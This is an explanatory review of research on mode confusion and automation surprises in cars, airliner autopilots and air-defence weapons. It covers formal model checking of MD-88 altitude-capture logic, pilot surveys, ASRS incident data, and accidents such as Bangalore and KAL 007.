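# Mode awareness and automation surprises when control shifts between human and machine: cockpit evidence and its meaning for weapons

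## Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

Many automated systems have more than one mode. A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds to inputs and events and which goals it pursues. The person in charge of one needs mode awareness, which means knowing the current mode, what the system does in it, and what will change it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began to treat the loss of that knowledge as a hazard in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when airlines were adopting aircraft whose computers could fly most of a flight. The same hazard arises in cars, in anaesthesia equipment, and in weapons that can fire with or without a person's approval.

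### A cruise control on a wet night

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a drive Degani made one rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, so he set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off. By the time he reached his exit he had forgotten about it, and nothing in the car indicated that it was still engaged. The ramp ran downhill, then up to a curve and a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal to coast, and the car slowed as he expected until it dropped just below 40, when the cruise control resumed with a jolt. He lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

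Lifting a foot from the gas pedal is a single input, but its effect depends on the mode. Andre and Degani's model gives the cruise control five states:

| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | What follows when the driver's foot comes off the gas pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car slows |
| On, no speed set | Driver | The car slows |
| On, speed stored after braking | Driver | The car slows |
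| Engaged, overridden with the gas pedal | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then the machine holds it there |
| Engaged and active | Machine | The foot is already off; the machine holds the speed |

Only the change from the overridden state back to the active one happens without any movement by the driver, and this change surprised Degani. A touch on the brake would have prevented it. To foresee it, a driver would need a correct model of the states and transitions, a view of the events that trigger them, and some way of keeping track of the current state. Andre and Degani insist that the display should keep track of the state, without relying on the driver's memory. By that standard, the design fails every driver, because the controls look the same when the system is on with no speed set as when it is engaged and overridden. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could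 not tell from the controls whether the car would keep slowing. A driver who remembered setting the speed could tell, so this conclusion depends on the judgement that designers should not rely on memory, which seems reasonable after ten miles of night driving.

People often use several terms for an episode like this interchangeably, but the order of events in Degani's drive helps to distinguish them. Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the operator believes about the mode or its behaviour and the truth, whether or not an error follows. Degani's confusion began somewhere in those ten miles and did no harm while his foot stayed on the pedal. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Degani made one when he coasted down the ramp. An automation surprise occurs when automation acts, or fails to act, in a way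 its operator did not expect, as happened to Degani at 40 miles per hour.

That last definition rightly includes failures to act. Andre and Degani's other example is a universal remote control. Someone starts a film with the remote in VCR mode, the phone rings, and the mute button does nothing because muting works only in TV mode. The error wastes a few seconds, and the remote stays in VCR mode until somebody presses another button.

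### From word processors to supervisory control

Early research on mode error dealt mainly with word processors and other devices that, like the remote control, changed mode only when the user changed it. In a text editor with insert and overwrite modes, the same keystroke can add a letter or replace one. The psychologist Donald Norman classed such errors as slips, in which a person means to do the right thing but does something else. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, find that classification awkward because the user presses the key he meant to press, and the failure is partly in his assessment of the situation.

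Modern aircraft still allow the kind of mode error found in word processors. On some, pilots enter a descent angle or a vertical speed in the same window, and the mode determines which one the digits set. Woods and colleagues believe that confusion between the two contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot appears to have entered "33" for a descent of 3.3 degrees while the automation was in the mode that treats those digits as 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 800 feet per minute, roughly a quarter of that rate.

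Pilots of such aircraft spend much of their time in supervisory control, setting goals for automation, watching it and stepping in when needed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that the word-processor idea of mode error no longer covers what can go wrong in this work. A cockpit mode may change because a pilot selects a new one, because the aircraft reaches a target entered earlier, or because the system acts to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. An indirect mode change, such as the cruise control's return at 40, is triggered by a condition, a limit or another input rather than by an operator's direct command at that moment.

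Sarter and Woods describe a more serious case, the Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one he had entered before, which he may not have realised. The automation had therefore switched to a mode for levelling off at the earlier altitude, and selecting a lower one in that mode activated "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation maintains the target speed by pitching the nose down. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. Woods and colleagues count at least five ways to activate open descent on that aircraft, three of which don't involve explicitly selecting it.

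Indirect mode changes mean that an operator can err by doing nothing. A word processor user has to do something wrong to make a mode error, but the operator of a system that runs for long stretches and changes mode along the way can also fail to act when needed. Sarter and Woods add these errors of omission to the older errors of commission. The consequences may also take a long time to show, which makes the mistake harder to catch. A second pilot complicates things further, since either pilot can change the mode without the other's agreement. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, the journal version of the argument, Sarter and Woods (1995) attribute the new kinds of error to designers who add modes without helping operators with the extra work of tracking them.

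Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, describe three mode problems. The operator may misidentify the current mode, not understand how the system behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next transition will bring. Sarter and Woods credit a similar list, made up of pilots' questions, to the human factors researcher Earl Wiener, who had spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989). According to Wiener, pilots on a highly automated flight deck most often ask "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?"

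The two lists correspond only loosely. "What will it do next?" is plainly a failure to predict the next transition. "What is it doing?" suggests a pilot who has not identified the mode, and "why is it doing that?" suggests one who sees the behaviour but cannot connect it with the mode, though either question could come from either failure. Degani, on the exit ramp, knew how a cruise control behaves but had the mode wrong, so his prediction was wrong too. The distinction matters for remedies, because a clearer mode label would have helped him but would not help a pilot who reads the label correctly and does not know what the mode does. Sarter and Woods add another question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?", which an operator asks after missing an indirect change.

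### How pilots operate an airliner's autoflight system

An airliner's autoflight system combines an autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, a flight director, which shows the pilots what pitch and bank to fly, and autothrust, which sets engine power. The US aviation regulator's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25 1329 1C* (FAA, 2014), treats these and their mode indications as one flight guidance system.

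Pilots give the autopilot instructions in two places. A panel below the windscreen has knobs and display windows for target speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, and buttons for selecting modes. The flight management computer, which pilots program through a keypad and screen, holds the route and calculates a path and speed profile along it. When a pilot selects a navigation mode on the panel, the autopilot follows that calculated path instead of the targets in the windows.

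Suppose an aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to climb to 11,000. The pilot turns the altitude knob until the window reads 11,000. On many types the aircraft does not start climbing until the pilot also presses a button for a climb mode such as "flight level change". The engines then go to climb power, and the autopilot holds the target speed by raising or lowering the nose. Meanwhile another mode, altitude capture, is armed, which means it has been selected but becomes active only when a stated condition is met. Here it becomes active when the aircraft comes close to 11,000 feet, then rounds off the climb and gives way to altitude hold. The pilot has used two controls, and the vertical mode has changed three times, twice without further input. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, some pilots entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised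 when the aircraft carried on as before.

That example follows only the vertical modes. The FAA's guidance also lists lateral modes, such as heading hold, and thrust modes. An aircraft has one mode of each kind active at once, which is why Degani and colleagues describe a system's status as a vector of all its active modes. The modes also interact. In some combinations the engines hold the target speed, and in others the aircraft holds it by raising or lowering its nose. At Bangalore the pilot did not notice the switch from one to the other.

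An annunciation is any signal by which a system tells its operator its mode or a change of mode. The main one in a cockpit is the flight mode annunciator, or FMA, a strip on each pilot's primary display that names the active and armed autoflight modes. The panel shows what the pilot asked for, and the FMA shows what the system is actually set to do. The questions that the Flight Safety Foundation wants a pilot to be able to answer at any moment include "What did I tell the aircraft to do?" and whether the aircraft is doing it. The pilot can check the first on the panel and the second on the FMA and the flight instruments. For large helicopters, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires the system to indicate its current mode to the crew and does not count the position of a selector switch as an indication, so Degani's cruise control would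 not have met this requirement.

The colours and formats of mode displays vary between makers. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a system for smaller aircraft that shows armed modes in white and active modes in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in reversed colours for ten seconds. Pilots who look elsewhere during that time miss the cue that the mode has changed, and the label that remains is correct but easy to overlook.

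### Engagement modes and changes of control

Some weapons have both a semi-automatic engagement mode, in which they fire only after an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic one, in which they fire unless an operator stops them. The main documented case of trouble with these modes involves Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system. In 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

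If the operator does nothing, the battery holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches the missile in automatic mode. A crew that mistakes automatic mode for semi-automatic can therefore commit a mode error by waiting while it tries to identify the target, much as Degani did by letting the car coast. A crew that makes the opposite mistake will wait for a launch that does not come, which may be fatal to the people the battery protects.

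Control authority is the power to decide and carry out an action, held at a given moment by the human, the machine or both. In an operator-invoked change of authority, the person starts the change, for instance by switching off the autopilot. In a system-invoked change, the machine starts it, as the cruise control did at 40 miles per hour. Indirect mode changes only partly overlap with system-invoked ones. At Bangalore, the pilot's own input triggered the change, and the automation switched from one way of flying the aircraft to another.

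One proposal for keeping people aware of mode changes is "management by consent", under which every member of the human team must agree to a change before it takes effect. Woods and colleagues see a benefit, since each agreement would leave a trace in the operators' memory, but they point out that having to check every change would give people back some of the work automation is supposed to remove. In weapons, semi-automatic mode requires consent to each shot, but the system may not require anyone's consent to leave that mode. If it doesn't, the requirement for consent to each shot can lapse without the crew's knowledge.

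### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from methods with different weaknesses. Formal analysis, such as the small cruise-control model, can prove that a display looks the same in two different states, but it cannot predict how many drivers this will mislead, or how often. Incident reports and accident investigations cover real operations, but pilots can report only the mode changes they eventually noticed, and Woods and colleagues warn that knowing how an event ended biases judgements of the people involved. Simulator studies can detect the changes that pilots never notice and measure how often this happens, but researchers design the scenarios to provoke trouble. Sarter and Woods filled theirs with events meant to probe mode awareness, so the failure rates they measured cannot be read as rates for ordinary flights.

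Experiments on new displays and on handovers of control compare designs under equal conditions, but usually in tasks simpler and calmer than real operations. Evidence from weapons in service has the highest stakes and the fewest cases. A single shootdown can show how a confusion arose, but not how common it is. Numbers from one method therefore cannot replace numbers from another, and a claim about weapons based on cockpit data needs a separate argument that the cockpit resembles the weapon in the relevant respect.

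## What formal analysis of mode logic shows

The cruise control that surprised Degani is a small state machine with five states and a handful of events that move it between them. An autopilot's mode logic has the same form on a larger scale. According to *Pilot autopilot interaction*, logical statements make up more than 80 per cent of the code in modern autoflight systems, and continuous equations make up the rest. Analysts can therefore search that logic, without a pilot or an aircraft, for places where it would surprise a pilot.

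### Running two machines side by side

A state machine consists of states, events, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. Some events are operator actions, such as pressing a button, and others happen to the system, such as reaching an altitude. A full description also includes what the display shows in each state, so that an analyst can find states that look alike but respond differently to the same event, as two of the cruise control's states did.

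An analyst can also write down the operator's understanding as a state machine. It normally has fewer states than the real system, because pilots can fly with an autopilot without knowing its every detail. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, feeds every event to both machines and compares them. If the system is in state *s* and the operator's model is in state *u*, an event *e* moves the pair (*s*, *u*) to (*F*(*s*, *e*), *G*(*u*, *e*)), where *F* is the system's set of rules and *G* is the model's. The comparison needs a condition relating the two states, for example that the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot is set to do so.

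A program starts from the initial pair, applies every event to it, and repeats this for each new pair until no more appear. The search must end if the number of states is finite. If it reaches a pair that breaks the condition, the events that led there are a scenario for an automation surprise. Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search model checking.

Altitude and speed take far too many values for such a search, so Rushby leaves them out. To study a level-off, he records only whether the aircraft has come near the chosen altitude or reached it. He also lets events occur in physically impossible orders, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. The model therefore allows behaviour that the real aircraft does not, and a surprise found in it may be impossible in flight. But if the model contains no surprise of the kind he checks for, a stricter version contains none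 either.

### The altitude an MD-88 failed to capture

Rushby's example is a case that Everett Palmer published in 1995, from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot in this case has several pitch modes. Vertical speed (VERT SPD) climbs at a set rate, indicated air speed (IAS) climbs at whatever rate keeps a set speed, and altitude hold (ALT HLD) stays level. If pilots arm altitude capture, the autopilot switches by itself to a levelling-off mode (ALT CAP) near the chosen altitude, and then to ALT HLD.

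One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in VERT SPD. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at that rate. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

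The captain's diagnosis was wrong. Capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it on entering ALT CAP, and from then on only ALT CAP limited the climb. Turning the wheel put the autopilot back into VERT SPD, with nothing to limit the climb. The only sign of this vulnerable state was that the FMA's armed-mode field went blank. No display could have stopped the captain in a tenth of a second, but the field stayed blank for the rest of the climb to 5,000 feet, which would take roughly 15 seconds at the rate he had set.

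Rushby tested the logic against a mental model that a pilot might plausibly hold. In this model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The assumed pilot pays no attention to ALT CAP.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes |
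|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, or moves the control for that mode | Switches to that mode | The limit on the climb is unchanged |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if it was armed | The same |
| Aircraft comes near the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, switches to ALT CAP and disarms capture | The limit is unchanged |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If ALT CAP is active or capture is armed, switches to ALT HLD and disarms capture | The limit has done its work and is now off |

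In the real system, the climb has a limit if capture is armed or ALT CAP is active. The pilot's belief should agree with that at every point. Rushby gave both sets of rules to Murφ, a state exploration program from Stanford University, which found a disagreement after three events in 0.24 seconds:

| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Does the climb have a limit? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
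| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot turns the vertical speed wheel | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |

This is Palmer's incident without the numbers.

### Repairing the logic and checking it again

Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had found the same flaw in 1997 by reading through a formal specification by hand. Their remedy was to keep capture armed until the aircraft is level at the chosen altitude. When Rushby made this change to his rules, the flaw disappeared, but the search turned up another. A pilot who selected ALT HLD during the climb would now disarm capture without expecting to. Rushby found the same problem in Leveson and Palmer's specification. He changed the rule so that ALT HLD only suspends capture until the pilot resumes the climb.

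The next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button during the level-off would disarm capture and expect the aircraft to climb on, while the autopilot, still in ALT CAP, went on levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. With this change the search found no disagreement in any reachable state. There are only seven, so a reader can check them by hand:

| State | Limit, in fact and in the pilot's mind | Pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD | Pilot presses the capture button | Aircraft comes near the altitude | Aircraft reaches the altitude |
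|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, capture not armed (three states) | No | Chosen mode, not armed | Same mode, armed | No change | No change |
| VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, capture armed (three states) | Yes | Chosen mode, armed | Same mode, not armed | ALT CAP, armed | ALT HLD, not armed |
| ALT CAP, capture armed (one state) | Yes | Chosen mode, armed | Ignored | No change | ALT HLD, not armed |

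When the captain turns the wheel, the system now moves from the bottom row to the middle one, and the limit stays in force. If each pitch mode is counted separately, six events in seven states make 42 cases. Subtracting one for the ignored button gives 41, the number Murφ reported.

Matching the pilot's model does not make this a good autopilot. If capture is still armed and the aircraft is still near the target altitude, the repaired logic might switch straight back to ALT CAP after the pilot selects VERT SPD. Leveson and Palmer had warned of such "ping-ponging" between modes. A button that does nothing in one mode can also confuse pilots.

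The rules also may not match the real aircraft, as Rushby himself points out. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, describes the MD-80 family differently. He says vertical speed mode never levels off at the selected altitude, and adjusting the vertical speed removes that altitude from the window. In both accounts, a pilot who adjusts the climb rate during a level-off loses the altitude limit. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001), another formal analysis of Palmer's case, also describes a pilot's action cancelling the planned level-off after an automatic mode change.

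### When the display leaves out what the pilot needs

The captain could in principle have read the FMA. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) describes an autopilot, modeled from extensive simulator flights, whose display would not have been enough. When a pilot changes the chosen altitude during a level-off, the result depends on the altitude at which the level-off began.

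Suppose a crew is climbing to 11,000 feet and the autopilot has begun to level off when a controller asks for 10,000 instead. If the level-off began at 9,900 feet, the autopilot accepts 10,000 as its new target, but if it began at 10,100, the autopilot keeps climbing at the set vertical speed with no target altitude.

The starting point also differs from one climb to the next. The autopilot begins to level off when the height still to climb equals *r*²/(2*Ng*), where *r* is the rate of climb, *N* is the acceleration of the manoeuvre in units of *g*, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the rate of climb therefore makes the level-off begin four times as far below the target. The pilot can see the chosen altitude and vertical speed, the active mode and the current altitude, but none of these gives the altitude at which the level-off began. As with the cruise control, even an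 expert would have to remember it.

Formal models can test displays as well as logic. Rushby added a forgetful pilot to the repaired MD-88 model, using a rule that can flip the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. The search immediately found many disagreements between the pilot's belief and the system. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, had the pilot look at it before every input, and relaxed the condition so that belief and system had to agree only after each input. With these changes, the search found no errors.

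Much of that result comes from the assumption that the pilot always looks at the light. Such a pilot would have avoided the trap in the original logic too, because the light would have gone out when the autopilot entered ALT CAP. The MD-88 already had an equivalent indication in the armed field of the FMA, but the captain had no time to read it.

The relaxed condition is reasonable when a surprise comes from something the pilot does, but it overlooks errors of omission. For a Patriot battery, where doing nothing may be dangerous, the operator's beliefs would have to match the engagement mode and the state of the launchers at every moment.

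### Design patterns that invite confusion

An analyst without a mental model to compare can still search a design for features that have caused trouble before. Leveson and her colleagues drew up six categories of these in 1997. Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, applied some of them to a flight guidance system, which supplies most of the examples here:

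| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The same input means different things in different modes | One wheel sets the pitch angle in one mode and the vertical speed in another |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Choosing another lateral mode cancels an armed lateral approach, but choosing another vertical mode does not cancel an armed vertical approach |
| Indirect mode changes | Flying too fast switches on the flight director |
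| Limits on the operator's authority | A protection function takes control and the pilot cannot override it |
| Unintended side effects | On the MD-88, changing the climb rate during a level-off removes the altitude limit |
| Missing feedback | With either of two navigation modes armed, only the lights beside the buttons show which it is |

Miller and Potts worked at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins on a joint project with NASA. Their hypothetical system, for a business jet or commuter aircraft, was simplified from several real designs. They built a version that ran connected to a cockpit mock-up, with a diagram of the active modes, and a mathematical version for a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs.

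To find indirect mode changes, the engineers used the prover to try to prove a claim they expected to be false, that no mode ever changes without an input from the crew. The proof failed on exactly the three cases that contradicted the claim. Flying too fast could switch on the flight director or its guidance cues, navigation mode could move from one armed stage to the next after a minimum time, and it could start tracking once it had captured its signal. The reverse claim, that every crew input changes some mode, failed in seven cases. Once the engineers had added the known exceptions to that claim, they could use the prover to confirm in little more than a minute that there were no others, and they could repeat the check whenever the design changed.

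Most of these findings need not confuse anyone. One of the seven "ignored" inputs, turning the wheel in pitch mode, changes the target angle but not the mode. Miller and Potts doubt that the step between the two armed stages should count as a mode change, since a crew could hardly detect it. This kind of search lists every candidate that fits a given definition, but people who know flying still have to decide which ones matter.

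The difference between the lateral and vertical approach modes seems a more useful finding. Reviewers missed it in several inspections of the written specification, but it was obvious in the diagram.

The system also lacked the modes most likely to cause trouble. Miller and Potts had not yet modelled the mode for levelling off at a selected altitude, because it was one of the more complicated. They also left out the complex vertical navigation modes of newer aircraft, which they name as a main source of mode confusion.

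Rushby notes that engineers in other fields routinely search tens of millions of states, so scale alone is probably not the obstacle. The slides *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) report a check of 4,319 logical expressions defining mode transitions, which found 57 cases where the rules did not determine a single outcome. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to the specification of a driving system and found 23 transitions with the same defect and 52 that broke at least one of their conditions for a clear interface.

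### Where the assumed pilot comes from

The result of a comparison depends on the mental model the analyst writes down. Rushby suggests basing it on training materials, but these can leave out a great deal. Researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules governing transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. Riley reports that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. Many of the MD-11's annunciations also looked similar even though the aircraft could behave very differently.

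Pilots can safely be unaware of the steps in between if the aircraft ends up doing what they expected, so a rule missing from the training material is not necessarily a hazard. Formal comparison can separate harmless gaps from dangerous ones. The training material covers fewer than half of the 289 rules, so it would be unwise to assume that all the gaps are harmless.

Real pilots also differ from one another. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, 202 airline pilots explained five unexpected behaviours of aircraft automation, and the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent depending on the scenario. Rushby replies to this kind of objection that he is looking for designs prone to error and does not need to describe any particular pilot. That is a fair defence when the search finds a surprise, provided the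 assumed beliefs are reasonable, but a weaker one when it finds none, because a design that agrees with one plausible mental model may still surprise pilots who hold another. An analyst can run several models, but cannot be sure they include every plausible one.

The conditions need the same care. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, an earlier paper from the NASA and Rockwell Collins project, Butler, Miller and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees that analysts have listed every property they need or stated each one correctly. The paper itself contains an error of the second kind. As printed, its formula for ignored inputs includes a stray "not", which makes it mean that no crew input ever changes a mode.

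Some causes of confusion lie outside the mode logic. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test of a simulated engine failure, after it unexpectedly changed to altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without protection against extreme pitch. A search of the transitions could have found the mode change, but finding the missing protection would have required a model of how the aircraft flies in each mode. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not cover a pilot who is overloaded, or who knows the right mental model but cannot recall it in time.

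Some researchers have tried to fill these gaps by combining methods. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs model checking with simulations that run through time. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis method that covers organisations and safety culture as well as people and software.

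Murφ finds the MD-88 sequence however often pilots adjust the climb rate during a level-off, so its result doesn't show how frequently the sequence occurs in service. Riley reports that the design caused a number of altitude deviations when the aircraft first entered service, which was established only once pilots were flying it.

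## What incident reports, accident investigations and pilot surveys show

Most field evidence on mode confusion, including the MD-80's altitude deviations, comes from aircraft in service. Pilots answer questionnaires or write reports after something has gone wrong. Less often, investigators reconstruct a flight whose crew died.

### How often automation surprises airline pilots

In 1986 and 1987 Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether they agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft did. About 20 per cent said there were still modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots. They sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies, about 15 per cent, from pilots who averaged 944 hours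 on the aircraft. Their ratings broadly matched those of Wiener's pilots.

Agreement with the first statement does not measure how often pilots are surprised, since a pilot could agree after one surprise or fifty. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes, and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

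The researchers recruited pilots through a mailing by the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings, according to *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a second paper from the same survey. They asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an occasion. The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year comes to roughly one in every 110 flights. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines a median with an average and relies on pilots' memories.

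### Moving between levels of automation

Sarter and Woods also asked the 737 pilots to describe as many actual surprises as they could. The reports fell into several groups, the clearest of which were these:

| Source of the trouble | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The flight management computer rejected an entry | 54 | Three software versions were in use, each with its own format for an altitude restriction |
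| The logic of the vertical navigation mode | 38 | The aircraft reached the computed point for starting down and stayed level |
| Mode changes that no pilot commanded | 28 | Vertical speed mode gave way to level change mode because the airspeed had drifted too far from its target |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 | A function for arriving at a point at a set time |
| Losing track of the active target | 10 | An altitude on the panel overrode the programmed descent |
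| Too many ways to do one task | 10 | Pilots were unsure which method suited the situation |
| Entries that did not carry over to related pages | 9 | A crew lowered the cruise speed, and the aircraft accelerated on starting down because the old descent speed remained |

Not all of these are mode problems. When the computer rejects an entry, for example, the pilot can see the rejection. The vertical navigation mode, which follows a path calculated by the flight management computer, produced the most reports when Sarter and Woods counted all its problems together. In 25 reports, pilots could not visualise this path, so they could not anticipate what the aircraft would do to stay on it.

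One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000 and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level even though the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation mode were all engaged, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path. The dive set off an air traffic control alert, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

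The crew's difficulty began when a controller's instruction no longer matched the plan in the computer, not when they switched the automation off. The modes that pilots control from the panel are a level of automation between full automatic navigation and hand flying. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots have the most trouble moving between these levels, because they have to keep track of several modes and of targets stored in different places. Pilots make these changes mostly in climb and descent, when they are already busiest.

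To check this against behaviour, Sarter watched 10 crews in 15 simulator training sessions on the 737-300. With few exceptions, crews had trouble with basic operations only in the early sessions. In later sessions they still had trouble disengaging some modes, anticipating vertical navigation and keeping track of changes they had not commanded. Pilots also tended to regard the panel and the computer as separate systems and "escape" to the panel when the computer became too much for them. Designers had made the two work as one system, so a target left in the computer could still apply after pilots switched to the panel.

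This evidence shows where pilots have difficulty, but not how risky each kind of transition is, because Sarter and Woods did not count how often pilots changed automatic modes or took over by hand. If pilots change modes much more often than they disconnect the autopilot, mode changes could cause more trouble overall even if each one were safer.

### Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System

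The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a NASA database of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots and controllers. In 1990 and 1991, analysts for the U.S. Department of Transportation classified ASRS reports on flight management system errors. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 reports from airline crews and found 558 that mentioned automation. In 234 of them the automation had surprised the crew, and Trippe and Mauro coded what happened before, during and after each surprise.

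Their main categories show a cluster late in the flight:

| What surprised the crew | Reports | Share during arrival or approach | Share set off by a pilot's action, where the trigger is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the vertical path | 48 | 79% | 73% |
| Departure from course | 35 | 37% | 71% |
| Wrong altitude | 33 | 75% | 84% |
| Wrong airspeed | 27 | 48% | 64% |
| Autopilot disconnection | 11 | 55% | 20% |
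| Unexpected mode change | 10 | 50% | 56% |

Arrival and approach accounted for 55 per cent of the surprises and cruise for only 13 per cent, which supports Sarter and Woods's point about busy phases. Trippe and Mauro suggest that controllers make more demands on crews near the airport, and that crews respond by using the automation heavily, which exposes mistakes they made earlier in the flight. Of the departures from course, 37 per cent occurred in the climb below 10,000 feet.

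The ten unexpected mode changes are only 4 per cent of the total, but other surprises probably involved modes too. Trippe and Mauro coded each event by what surprised the crew, and a crew that misses a mode change may notice only that the aircraft is too high. In 149 cases the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed anything wrong.

Pilots' errors in operating the automation set off 140 (66 per cent) of the 213 surprises with a known trigger. In 73 of those 140, the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. The other 28 per cent of the errors had no such outside trigger. Trippe and Mauro recommend better training, displays that predict the flight path, and fewer awkward instructions from controllers.

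In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew recovered, 110 crews used some form of automation and 90 resorted to manual flight. Crews surprised while using vertical navigation took manual control in 42 per cent of cases, stayed with that mode in 32 per cent, and moved down to panel modes in 22 per cent. When the surprise came in a panel mode, 64 per cent kept using the panel.

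Pilots noticed the problem first in 78 per cent of the cases, but in 63 per cent of departures from course the controller noticed before the crew did. The Dutch pilots said they had noticed 89 per cent of their latest surprises themselves, while an alerting system had caught 7 per cent and a colleague 5 per cent. None credited a controller. The difference probably reflects how each study gathered its cases. A pilot whom a controller has just caught off course has a strong reason to file a report, while a questionnaire about the last time a pilot wondered what the automation was doing brings up smaller incidents that nobody outside the cockpit noticed.

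### Korean Air Lines 007

Some crews never notice a mode error. Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 with 269 people on board, left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983. Its planned route passed over Bethel in western Alaska, then followed waypoints across the North Pacific, clear of Soviet airspace.

The aircraft had an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements and can steer the autopilot along a programmed route. After take-off, a crew would normally fly a fixed heading and then turn the autopilot's mode switch to inertial navigation. This only armed the mode, which became active when the aircraft was within about 7.5 nautical miles of the programmed track and heading towards it. Until then, the autopilot kept flying the old heading.

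The aircraft settled on a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees a few minutes after take-off and kept it. When it was near Bethel, a military radar recorded it about 12 nautical miles north of its route, but nobody warned the crew. It drifted farther off course for hours while the pilots radioed position reports as if they were on the planned route. The aircraft crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin, both Soviet territory. More than five hours after take-off, a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing everyone on board.

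The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, completed its investigation in 1993, after Russia handed over the flight recorders. It found that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading and that the crew did not notice why. They had either left the autopilot in heading mode or selected inertial navigation when the aircraft was already too far from the track for that mode to engage.

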